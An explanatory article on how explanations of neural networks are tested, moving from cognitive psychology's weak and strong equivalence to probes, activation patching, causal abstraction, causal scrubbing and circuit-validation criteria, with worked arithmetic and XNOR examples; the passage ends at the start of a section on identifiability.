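# How explanations of neural networks are tested against intermediate computations and error patterns

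## What does it mean for an explanation of a neural network to be right?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, and only in small part from instructions written by a programmer. Networks label images, translate text and, as large language models, answer questions. Engineers can look up every one of these numbers and still not know how the network arrives at a given answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and they produce explanations, which are claims that a network does a task by certain steps. An explanation can predict every output correctly and still be wrong about the steps. Cognitive psychologists faced this problem with human minds decades before large language models existed, and the distinctions they drew are a good place to start.

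### What a network computes, and how

A neural network first converts an input such as "47 + 38 =" into lists of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using its trained weights and passes the results on, until the last layer produces an output. The weights are the same for every input, but the activations, which are the numbers computed at each layer and position, depend on the input. One run of an input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and a language model makes one forward pass for each token (a word or a piece of a word) it produces. Researchers use the term circuit for the components, together with their connections, that they think carry out a particular task.

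Suppose a network answers addition problems correctly. We then know the function it computes, which is the pairing of each input with its output, but we don't know its algorithm, which is the procedure that leads from one to the other. Similarly, two children might add 47 and 38 by different methods. The first works in columns. She adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. The second starts at 47 and counts up by ones, 38 times. Both get 85, and if they are careful, both will add every other pair of whole numbers correctly too. Nobody could tell from their answers alone which child used which method.

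Other observations would settle it quickly:

| | Working in columns | Counting up by ones |
|---|---|---|
| Values on the way to 85 | a 5 in the units, a carried 1 | 48, 49, 50 and so on up to 84 |
| A likely slip | 75, from a forgotten carry | 84 or 86, from a miscount |
| What makes a problem costly | more digits | a larger second number |

Each column of the table is a signature, the pattern of readings that a given algorithm should produce under a given test. The same logic applies if we replace the children with two networks.

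Two explanations can predict the same outputs but disagree about the steps that produce them. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. The rule (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n fits these outputs, and so does the same rule with + (2n − n) at the end instead of + n. Flanagan thought it too strict to demand the real process, and would have counted both rules as explanations. Buller replies that the rules are conflicting hypotheses about what the machine does, because a machine running the second rule passes through states that a machine running the first does not. Buller seems right, since anyone who wants to repair a network, or predict how it will behave after its internals are edited, needs to know the steps it actually takes.

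(The example has a second trap in it. On the inputs 1 to 5 the long product is zero, so the rule "return n" fits as well, and only the sixth input exposes it. That mistake is about the function, and more data will correct it. More data of the same kind will never decide between Flanagan's two rules.)

### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew the distinction in terms the field still uses. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. For Buller, using the same algorithm means that the states between input and output correspond one to one across the two procedures and occur in the same order.

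A simple mechanism can be enough for weak equivalence. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist Michael Dawson, describes ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. Some users were hard to persuade that ELIZA was not human, although it did little more than fit their sentences into templates and return a suitable reply. Weizenbaum himself remarked on how little machinery the illusion needed.

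A system's functional architecture is the set of basic operations that are built into it and from which its algorithms are composed. Dawson (2013), in *Mind, Body, World*, illustrates the idea with electrical switches. In 1938 the engineer Claude Shannon designed a circuit that was off when exactly 0 or 2 of its 4 relays were closed and on otherwise. His first version needed 20 components and his simplified version 14. Both versions compute the same function with the same kinds of parts, but the parts are arranged differently. Dawson then imagines two circuits whose logical operations are arranged identically. One has a ready-made device for every operation, and the other builds each operation out of AND, OR and NOT. These two circuits have the same function and arrangement but different architectures. So two systems that compute the same function may use different algorithms, and two that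 use the same algorithm may have different architectures.

Engineers choose a neural network's basic operations, such as multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear functions, whereas a brain's have to be discovered. Knowing these operations helps, but less than it might seem to, because hardly anyone wants an explanation at that level of detail. A complete list of the multiplications in a forward pass would be accurate but wouldn't help the reader understand how the network adds. A useful explanation mentions digits and carries, and then somebody has to decide how large a single step may be. Pylyshyn's *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book, treats this as one of the hardest problems in modelling the mind and quotes a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research. If the steps are too large, the essential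 problem-solving may happen inside one of them and go unexplained, as when an explanation of an adding network includes a component labelled "finds the sum". If the steps are too small, each next step looks arbitrary, because the reason for it lies in a higher-level plan.

### Three kinds of evidence

If outputs can establish only weak equivalence, a psychologist who has only behaviour to study seems unable to establish anything stronger. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that psychologists could not, even in principle, use behaviour alone to decide between two models that predict the same behaviour. Pylyshyn's answer was that some behaviour is the output a model has to reproduce, while the rest consists of by-products that carry information about the process. Dawson illustrates this with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its designer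 wants it to write down the right sum. The designer doesn't choose how long it takes or which symbols are on the tape halfway through, but both follow from the algorithm. Pylyshyn sorted such by-products into three kinds of evidence.

Relative-complexity evidence concerns which problems are harder for a system. The best-known example is Sternberg's *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966). People memorised a short sequence of symbols, saw a test symbol and judged as quickly as they could whether it had been in the sequence. The task is too easy for errors to be informative, so Sternberg measured reaction time. The mean rose linearly with the length of the sequence, which he took as a sign that people compare the test symbol with the memorised ones one after another, at 25 to 30 symbols per second. *Searching Short-Term Memory*, a chapter of a laboratory manual, gives the mean reaction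 time as roughly 400 milliseconds plus 38 milliseconds for each memorised symbol.

A straight line is consistent with two algorithms. An exhaustive search checks the whole list before it answers, while a self-terminating search stops at a match. If the symbol is not on the list, both check all n items, so both predict 400 + 38n milliseconds. If the symbol is on the list, the self-terminating search checks (n + 1)/2 items on average, so its line should rise only half as steeply. With six items, a self-terminating search would take about 533 milliseconds for "yes" and 628 for "no", a difference that an experimenter can easily detect. Sternberg found the same slope for both answers, as exhaustive search predicts. *Effect of a simple experimental control* (2023) notes that the pattern recurs with letters, colours and words.

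It is odd to keep searching after finding the item. Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory* suggests that stopping to answer may take longer than finishing the scan. Buller concludes instead that the brain is not very efficient, so nobody should prefer a theory of it for its elegance. On either reading, a theorist who had picked the tidier algorithm in advance would have picked the wrong one. Other researchers have since proposed different accounts of the same data, but Sternberg reviewed them in 2016 and still judged exhaustive search the best.

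Pylyshyn argues that total time reveals little about which algorithm a system uses, because it depends on the machine. He instead identifies an algorithm by how its number of steps grows as the input changes. A computer that fetches stored items directly by name needs about the same number of steps however long its table is, whereas a Turing machine that imitates the same procedure needs a number that grows with the square of the table's length. Pylyshyn considers a match in this growth necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. Matching reaction times is not enough either, since a model that simply printed a plausible time beside each answer would fit the data and explain nothing. To infer steps from seconds, a researcher must assume that each basic operation takes a roughly constant time, and that assumption can fail. Buller argues that timing can favour one algorithm over another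 only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state, which many philosophers of cognitive science deny. Pylyshyn treats the constant time as an empirical assumption that earns trust when other methods lead to the same conclusions.

Error evidence concerns which wrong answers a system gives, and on which inputs. A high failure rate shows that a problem is hard, so it counts as evidence about relative complexity, whereas the content of the wrong answers may show what went wrong. In 1964 the psychologist R. Conrad analysed which letters people confused when they recalled them from short-term memory. People should confuse E with F if they stored the letters' shapes, and B with V if they stored the sounds. The confusions followed sound, and Conrad's result became standard evidence that short-term memory holds an acoustic code. Alan Baddeley later found the same with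 words that sounded alike, even when people read the words rather than heard them.

Errors can also be more common in one direction than the other. Dawson and Richard Harshman found that shape did matter in iconic memory, the very brief store that comes before short-term memory. People reported F or L for E more often than E for F or L. This fits a process that collects the strokes of a letter one by one and sometimes misses one, because an E without its bottom stroke is an F, while losing a stroke never turns an F into an E. In at least one case, researchers built a model on errors alone. BUGGY, which John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described in 1978, accounts for children's subtraction mistakes without timing data or interviews. It needed a large number of very detailed rules to explain mistakes that might look like random carelessness. Pylyshyn counts this as real evidence for those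 rules, but adds that it depends on a long chain of deduction.

Intermediate-state evidence, the most direct of the three, shows whether a system passes through the internal states that an explanation predicts. In their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, Newell and Simon studied such states by asking people to think aloud. One puzzle was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and the solver is told only that D is 5. The last column is D + D, which makes 10, so T must be 0 with 1 to carry. The next column is then L + L + 1, so R must be odd. "R is odd" is a typical intermediate state because the solver works it out on the way to the answer, and a solver who took another route might never reach it.

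One participant took twenty minutes and 2,186 words to solve the puzzle. Newell and Simon turned the transcript into a graph of 238 nodes, each representing a state of knowledge, with links for the steps between states and branches where the solver gave up on an idea and went back. From the links they inferred 14 condition-action rules, which they ran as a program. The program accounted for about 80 per cent of the graph (*Mind, Body, World* gives the figure as 75 to 80). This is a much stricter test than checking whether the program solves the puzzle, but it is weakened by the fact that the rules came from the same transcript they had to match. The model's economy counts in its favour, since 14 rules cover most of the 238 states. Pylyshyn also warns that people who think aloud skip some states and make up others afterwards to justify themselves.

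### From people to networks

Much of that trouble disappears with a network. Researchers can record every activation in a forward pass without asking for a report. They can also change one value halfway through and see what happens to the answer, which no psychologist could do with Newell and Simon's participant. Probes and activation patching, the main tools for reading and changing activations, have difficulties of their own. The activations also come without labels. The participant said in English that R was odd, whereas a network has a few thousand numbers at each position, and researchers have to show that some combination of them stands for a carried 1.

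Wrong answers are also easier to get. A network does not tire, so researchers can give it a million problems and record every mistake. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can see which wrong answers came close even on problems it got right. But a well-trained network may make few mistakes on ordinary problems, and researchers then have to look for inputs that cause them.

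Reaction time is the part of the human method that carries over worst to neural networks. In most networks, a forward pass runs through the same layers in the same order whether the problem is 2 + 2 or 47 + 38, so how long it takes doesn't show which problem is harder. Researchers need another measure, such as how often the network fails, how many layers it needs before the answer appears in its activations, or how much text a language model writes before it answers. For each measure, they have to argue that it tracks the steps of the algorithm, as was necessary for reaction time.

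Another difference is that the human experiments used a program or a search procedure to explain a person, whereas interpretability uses an algorithm such as column addition to explain a network. Claiming that the algorithm matches the network is different from claiming that the network matches a human mind, which would make the network an explanation of the person. Interpretability depends on the first claim and does not have to assume that networks think as people do. It does borrow its kinds of evidence from research on people, and some of the standards from that research may suit networks badly.

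*Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* contains a clear example of the second claim. Dawson trained perceptrons, very simple networks, to estimate the chance of a reward from combinations of cues. They did very badly when the reward depended on exactly one of two cues being present and that pattern signalled a low chance of reward. He then gave people a similar task, and they were more accurate where the perceptrons had done well than where the perceptrons had done badly. Dawson concluded that the perceptron was a plausible model of how people learn probabilities. This conclusion is about people, and he could reach it without tracing how the perceptrons arrived at their estimates. Conversely, if a network added numbers by a method that no person has ever used, an explanation that described that method would still be right.

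## Does the network compute and use the intermediate values that an explanation names?

If a network adds 47 and 38 column by column, some of its activations must contain the information that 7 and 8 make more than 9, so that a 1 must be carried, and later layers must use that information to get the tens digit right. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also require that such activations be capable of error. If a researcher sets them to "carry" when there is no carry, the answer should come out ten too high. Researchers could find information in activations well before they had good ways of showing that a network uses it. Finding the information does not prove that the network uses it, though for a while it was tempting to think so.

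### Reading a value with a probe

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read one chosen quantity from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To look for the carry, the researcher runs the network on several thousand addition problems, records the activations at one layer and position, and labels each record 1 if the units column produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't. She fits the probe to most of the records, without changing the network's weights, and tests it on the rest. If half of the test problems have a carry, guessing would score 50 per cent, so a score of 98 per cent shows that the activations contain information about the carry.

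A probe that predicts the carry from the network's activations may be working it out from the digits 7 and 8, even if the network never computes the carry. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

Their remedy was the control task, a made-up labelling that the network had no chance to learn. In the real task, the probe had to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. These are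 some of their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with about 40,000 training sentences:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned nonsense tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 units lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point and made it much more selective. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first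 layer, which helps if the probe is memorising.

Control tasks assume that the activations contribute nothing to predicting the random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. The paper's method gives the labelling task to the language model itself through a prompt. It reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its result on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. The assumption does look doubtful, because a random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually preserve which word it was.

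*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, rather than by its accuracy. The message is short if the activations show the property plainly, but longer if the probe has to memorise, because the message must then include everything the probe memorised. According to the paper, probes scored this way don't need the tuning for selectivity that ordinary probes need.

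Researchers still use control tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did, and newer studies adapt the control to whatever shortcut a probe might take. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the networks had to keep track of a state that changes along a sequence, so the control shuffled whole histories of states between sequences. On one task the control probes scored 24 per cent, the same as guessing from the position in the sequence, while the real probes scored 100 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed, when that state comes from the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer. States from early in the text succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control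 therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 in two models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### A readable value may go unused

None of these refinements shows that the network uses the value. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, all the sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with these judgements. Probes still read tense from the networks' sentence representations with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing would score 50. For networks trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses, the figure was 80 to 83 per cent.

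Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which already contained grammatical information from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on the ordinary data but started from random word vectors, probing accuracy for tense fell from 75–84 per cent to 60–63 per cent, which is still above chance. In a further experiment with artificial data, networks encoded a property well above chance even though the researchers had added it to the data as random noise. Training can therefore leave a value in the activations that plays no part in the task, and probing cannot distinguish it from a value that does.

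Another test is to remove the value and measure how much the network's predictions suffer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. One way to remove a property is to find the directions in activation space along which a linear probe reads it, then set the activations' components along those directions to zero. If BERT needs parts of speech to predict words, it should do worse without them. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it. This is a stronger reason to be cautious about inferring use from a probe's success than a few isolated cases of unused information would be.

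Removal has to be thorough, because a network may hold the same value along several directions. According to the subtitle of *Refit the Probe*, removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs a value. The title names a sensible precaution, which is to train a new probe after the removal and see whether it still succeeds. Even thorough removal can show only that a network depends on the carry, not that a carry of 1 adds ten to the answer. To show that, a researcher has to change the value and predict what follows. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) altered the information a network encoded about relative clauses and measured the effect on how the network matched verbs to their subjects.

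### Activation patching

Activation patching changes a value by borrowing one from another run of the same network. Suppose that a language model writes its answers one digit at a time, and a researcher suspects that a certain activation holds the carry. She could proceed as follows:

1. She runs the model on 47 + 38 and stores the activations. The answer is 85, so the first digit should be 8.
2. She runs it on 47 + 32, which has no carry. The answer is 79, so the first digit should be 7.
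3. She runs it on 47 + 32 again, but overwrites the suspected activation with the stored one from 47 + 38 and lets the later layers compute from there.
4. She compares how strongly the model prefers 8 to 7 in the three runs.

For the comparison she can use logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference is the score for 8 minus the score for 7. To make results comparable across problems, researchers often normalise it:

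normalised logit difference = (patched − unpatched) / (stored − unpatched)

Here "stored", "unpatched" and "patched" are the logit differences on 47 + 38, on 47 + 32, and on 47 + 32 with the borrowed activation. If they are 3, −2 and 2, the result is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. A result of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means that it moved the difference to its value on 47 + 38. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) connects patching with causal mediation analysis. In the terms of that analysis, the numerator is the indirect effect of changing the input, which is the part that passes through the patched activation, and the denominator is the total effect. If the two effects are equal for every pair of inputs, the whole influence of the input passes through that activation.

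A high score still doesn't show that the activation holds the carry. If the researcher patches an early layer at the position of the last digit, she may simply be replacing the 2 of 32 with the 8 of 38. The model then solves 47 + 38 from scratch and scores close to 1. The second digit of the answer can distinguish these cases. If the patch restored the 8, the model should write 85. If it moved only the carry, the model should write 89, because column addition gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 in the tens and 7 + 2 = 9 in the units. That answer is wrong for both problems, and it's hard to explain unless the network adds in columns and the patch moved the carry.

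Patching one component also affects everything that later layers compute from it. Path patching tests only one connection. The researcher computes what a later component would output if only its input from the patched component changed and the other routes kept their original values. She then replaces the later component's output with that result and runs the rest of the network. This lets her check, for example, whether the carry reaches the component for the tens digit directly or through a third component.

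The results also depend on how the researcher sets up the experiment. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that activation patching can give different results when the altered input or the score is changed. They also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A large effect shows that a component matters for the answer, but often several accounts of what the component does would explain the same effect. They recommend that researchers state the operation they think a component performs and work out beforehand which quantities a change should affect and which it should leave alone, as in the prediction of 89.

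### Matching the network with an algorithm

Researchers call a patch an interchange intervention when they make the same swap in the proposed algorithm and compare the two results. The theory behind the comparison is causal abstraction, which treats the network and the algorithm as two systems of variables, each of which gets its value from others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

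τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network (the low-level system) and H is the algorithm (the high-level one). Lᵢ is the network with an intervention i applied, such as overwriting two hidden units. Run stands for the values of all the variables when a system runs. τ (tau) translates the network's values into the algorithm's, for example a pattern of activations into "carry = 1", and ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into the matching one on the algorithm. The equation means that intervening on the network, running it and translating its values gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it applied.

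Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network small enough to check by hand. The network performs a task from psychology in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. People and chimpanzees can learn this, and some psychologists thought that it required symbols and was beyond neural networks. Let x1 and x2 be the first pair and x3 and x4 the second, each either 0 or 1. The algorithm uses the logical operation XNOR, which returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. It computes B1 = XNOR(x1, x2) and B2 = XNOR(x3, x4), and then the answer C = XNOR(B1, B2).

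The network never applies XNOR as such. It adds, subtracts and applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. Its first hidden layer has four units:

- ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), for the first pair
- ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3), for the second pair

The two units for the first pair add up to d1 = |x1 − x2|, which is 0 if the pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The other two add up to d2 = |x3 − x4|. A second hidden layer computes ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, so the output is

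ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99(d1 + d2))

and the network's answer counts as 1 when this output is 0. There are four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | d1 | d2 | Before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

(With inputs of 0 and 1, |d1 − d2| would be enough by itself. The subtraction is useful when other numbers stand for the objects. The pairs 5, 3 and 9, 8 both differ, but by 2 and by 1, so |d1 − d2| is 1 and would give the wrong answer. Subtracting 0.99 × 3 makes the total negative and the answer right. It would fail only if one gap were more than 199 times the other.)

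To compare the network with the algorithm, τ sets B1 to 1 if the two units for the first pair are equal and to 0 otherwise. It sets B2 the same way from the units for the second pair, and it does not use the second hidden layer.

The network can be run on (1, 1, 0, 1), the base, with hidden values copied from its run on (1, 0, 0, 0), the source. In the base, the first pair matches and the second differs, so d1 is 0, d2 is 1 and the answer is 0. In the source, the first pair differs, so its two hidden units are 1 and 0. Copying these values into the base run makes d1 equal to 1 while d2 stays at 1. The output becomes ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, and the answer changes from 0 to 1. The same swap in the algorithm sets B1 to 0 while B2 is already 0, and XNOR(0, 0) is 1, so the network and the algorithm agree. The source's answer was also 0, so the 1 cannot have been copied from the source. It arises only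 because the network compares the copied relation with the one it computed from the base.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for the first pair, and the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. If the base and the source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* checks a larger hand-built network for the same task, with three shapes in place of 0 and 1. Its 81 inputs give 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for a swap of one intermediate value, and 81³ = 531,441 for a swap of both from two different sources. The paper's code confirmed that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

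Another circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows what the swaps add to a probe. One part of it computes whether the first pair matches (B1), but the rest of the circuit doesn't use the result. Another part computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and the output copies it. A probe would read B1 from this circuit perfectly. But if we swap B1 from (1, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 1), the answer stays at 0, whereas the algorithm predicts 1. Over all 256 swaps, the circuit still agrees with the algorithm half of the time, because in half of them the base and the source have the same B1 and the algorithm predicts no change. An unused value would therefore score 50 per cent on this task, and any reported accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline of this kind.

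The definition has to limit which interventions are permitted. Interchange interventions use only values that the network reaches on some input. A researcher can also steer a network by adding a large vector to its activations, perhaps along a direction in which they never vary on ordinary inputs. This may control the output very well, but it won't show how the network normally produces its output, and swapping the value along such a direction between two ordinary runs would change nothing. The translations need limits too, because without any, a researcher can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

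### Values that are spread over many neurons

The XNOR network was designed to give each pair two hidden units of its own. Training rarely produces such a neat arrangement. When Geiger's group trained a network on the same task by the usual method, the algorithm was not apparent in the weights. No assignment of neurons to B1 and B2 worked, because the network had spread both values over the same neurons.

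An example with two neurons shows why swapping neurons then fails. Suppose neurons a and b jointly hold a carry c and an unrelated value u, with a = c + u and b = c − u. In the base run, c is 0 and u is 1, so a is 1 and b is −1. In the source run, c is 1 and u is 0, so both neurons are 1. A researcher wants to give the base run the source's carry without changing u, which means making a equal to 2 and b equal to 0. Swapping a changes nothing, because it is 1 in both runs. Swapping b makes both neurons 1, which copies the source's u as well as its carry. But half the sum of the neurons is c, and half their difference is u, so she can get 2 and 0 by swapping half the sum and keeping half the difference. Geometrically, she has rotated the axes by 45 degrees (apart from a change of scale), swapped one coordinate and rotated back.

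With thousands of neurons, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns one by training an orthogonal matrix Q, which starts as an arbitrary rotation, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For each base and source, it rotates the two lists of activations, copies a chosen number of coordinates from the source to the base, rotates back and lets the network finish. The researcher runs the algorithm with the matching swap to find the answer that should result, and training adjusts Q to bring the network's output closer to that answer. After repeating this for many bases and sources, she measures interchange-intervention accuracy on base-source pairs not used in training. For the network trained to compare pairs, a rotation of one hidden layer was enough to recover the XNOR algorithm.

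A linear probe also finds directions in activation space, which can serve as a starting point for swaps. But training a probe selects directions that predict a label, whether or not a later layer uses them. Distributed alignment search selects directions whose values change the answer in the predicted way. This makes it a better test of whether the network uses those directions, but because the search optimises the same effect it is used to measure, it may create that effect where the network had no such mechanism.

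Rotation also works only if the network stores a value along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues mention an exception in small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues, including Geiger, trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's order of magnitude, so no rotation could separate the two. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form. This is weak evidence that none does, because nearly all the work they survey looked only for variables stored linearly.

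### Testing a whole explanation

A researcher may confirm that a network uses a carry and still be wrong about most of its procedure. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a complete hypothesis at once. The hypothesis consists of an algorithm and a map that assigns parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. If the hypothesis is correct, the network's behavior should stay the same when an activation that represents "the first pair matches" is replaced with its value on any other input whose first pair matches. The behavior should also stay the same when an activation outside the hypothesis is replaced with its value on any input.

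For the XNOR network with the base (1, 1, 0, 1), the procedure might take the first pair's hidden units from (0, 0, 1, 0), where the first pair also matches, and the second pair's units from (1, 1, 1, 0), where the second pair also differs. The network still answers 0, although its hidden units now come from two other inputs. In a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output and makes such substitutions at every connection, so little remains of the original run except what is important under the hypothesis. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains, and a wrong hypothesis should lower it a lot. If the hypothesis were that the first pair's units carry only the value of x1, the procedure could replace the units for 1, 1 with those for 1, 0, and over many random substitutions the answers would be no better than chance.

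Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesized algorithm only to decide which inputs can replace which others, and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. It therefore checks that the distinctions the hypothesis leaves out are irrelevant, but is much less sensitive to unnecessary distinctions that the hypothesis includes.

Some explanations are less specific and name only a circuit. Researchers test such a claim against three criteria. In what follows, F is a measure of performance such as the average logit difference, M is the whole network and C is the circuit.

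- **Faithfulness**: the circuit should do the task about as well as the whole network when the researcher disables everything outside it, so F(C) should be close to F(M).
- **Completeness**: the circuit should include everything that the network uses for the task. If the researcher also disables any set K of the circuit's components, the circuit and the whole network should suffer equally, so F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K).
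- **Minimality**: the circuit should contain nothing superfluous. For each component there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, losing that component as well makes a clear difference.

The test uses many sets K because components can be redundant. Suppose two components, p and q, each compute the carry, and later layers use whichever signal is stronger. A circuit that contains only p is faithful, since p is enough, but it is incomplete, because disabling p breaks the circuit while the whole network still works using q. In a circuit that contains both, disabling q alone has no effect, so q looks superfluous until p is disabled too. Checking every set is impractical for larger circuits (30 components have more than a billion subsets), so researchers test a sample. In real networks, later components can also partly compensate for a disabled one, which further complicates the test.

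The scores also depend on how researchers disable a component. They may set its activation to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, add random noise to it, or take its value from another input. If the component never produces zero in normal use, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any in training, and the resulting damage may have little to do with the task. An average keeps the typical size of the signal but may not match the activation for any actual input. A faithfulness score of 90 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method and the performance measure.

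All the tests so far judge an explanation mainly by the network's final answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this leaves the intermediate steps without a direct check. They divide the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps and require two translators for each stage. One reads the algorithm's symbols from the network's activations, much as a probe does, and the other turns symbols back into activations. In the XNOR network, the translator from symbols to activations could write "the pair differs" as the values 1 and 0 or as 0 and 1, and either would do, since the later layers use only their sum. Palumbo and colleagues then state four axioms, which fit into a small table:

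| | Compare internal states | Compare the network's final answers |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Start from the network's own state before a step. The algorithm's step should lead to the state that the network reaches next. | Let the algorithm do a single step and the network do all the others. The answer should stay the same. |
| All steps so far | Start both from the same input. After the same number of steps they should be in the same state. | Let the algorithm do the first steps and the network finish. The answer should stay the same. |

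No trained network will meet these conditions on every input, so each axiom allows a small rate of failure, ε. Researchers estimate this rate by counting failures on a test set and attach a confidence interval. If they find no failures in 1,000 problems, for example, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.4 per cent. The problems don't need labels, because researchers compare the network with the algorithm, not with the correct answers.

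The checks in the lower row of the table are needed even when every step has been checked separately, because small errors can add up. If each of 20 steps fails on a different 5 per cent of the inputs, the complete procedure fails on all of them. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published a well-known explanation of a small network that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). Palumbo and colleagues found that the original evidence compared individual steps and replaced individual components, but did not test how the steps worked in sequence. They ran the missing checks and report that the explanation satisfies all four axioms.

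The axioms are close to Buller's requirement for strong equivalence, that the states of the two procedures correspond one to one and in the same order. They may be too strict for some explanations, because they require translating symbols back into working activations at every stage, which interchange interventions don't require. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as a minimum that may not always be sufficient.

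Palumbo and colleagues' second case is their own small transformer (the design behind most large language models), which decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The formulas have ten clauses of two terms each and up to five variables. They concluded that the network's first block of layers sorts the formula into clauses and that its second tries out assignments. Five variables allow only 32 assignments. They also concluded that the network had not learned any of the fast methods computer scientists have for solving such formulas without trying every assignment. Correct answers alone could not have shown this. They worked out what the first block does from its attention patterns, which show the positions from which the network draws information. That did not work for the second block, so they fitted decision trees to its activations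 and then tested the resulting procedure against the axioms.

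## Can a wrong explanation pass these tests?

Suppose two researchers each propose an algorithm to explain the same network, and both report that the network agrees with their algorithm on every interchange intervention. Unless the two algorithms are the same one in different words, at least one researcher is wrong, and the test can't show which. Statisticians would say that the algorithm is not identifiable from this evidence, meaning that this kind of data could not single out one algorithm even in principle. Similarly, we can't work out two unknown numbers from their sum alone, however precisely we measure it.

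Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. They call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

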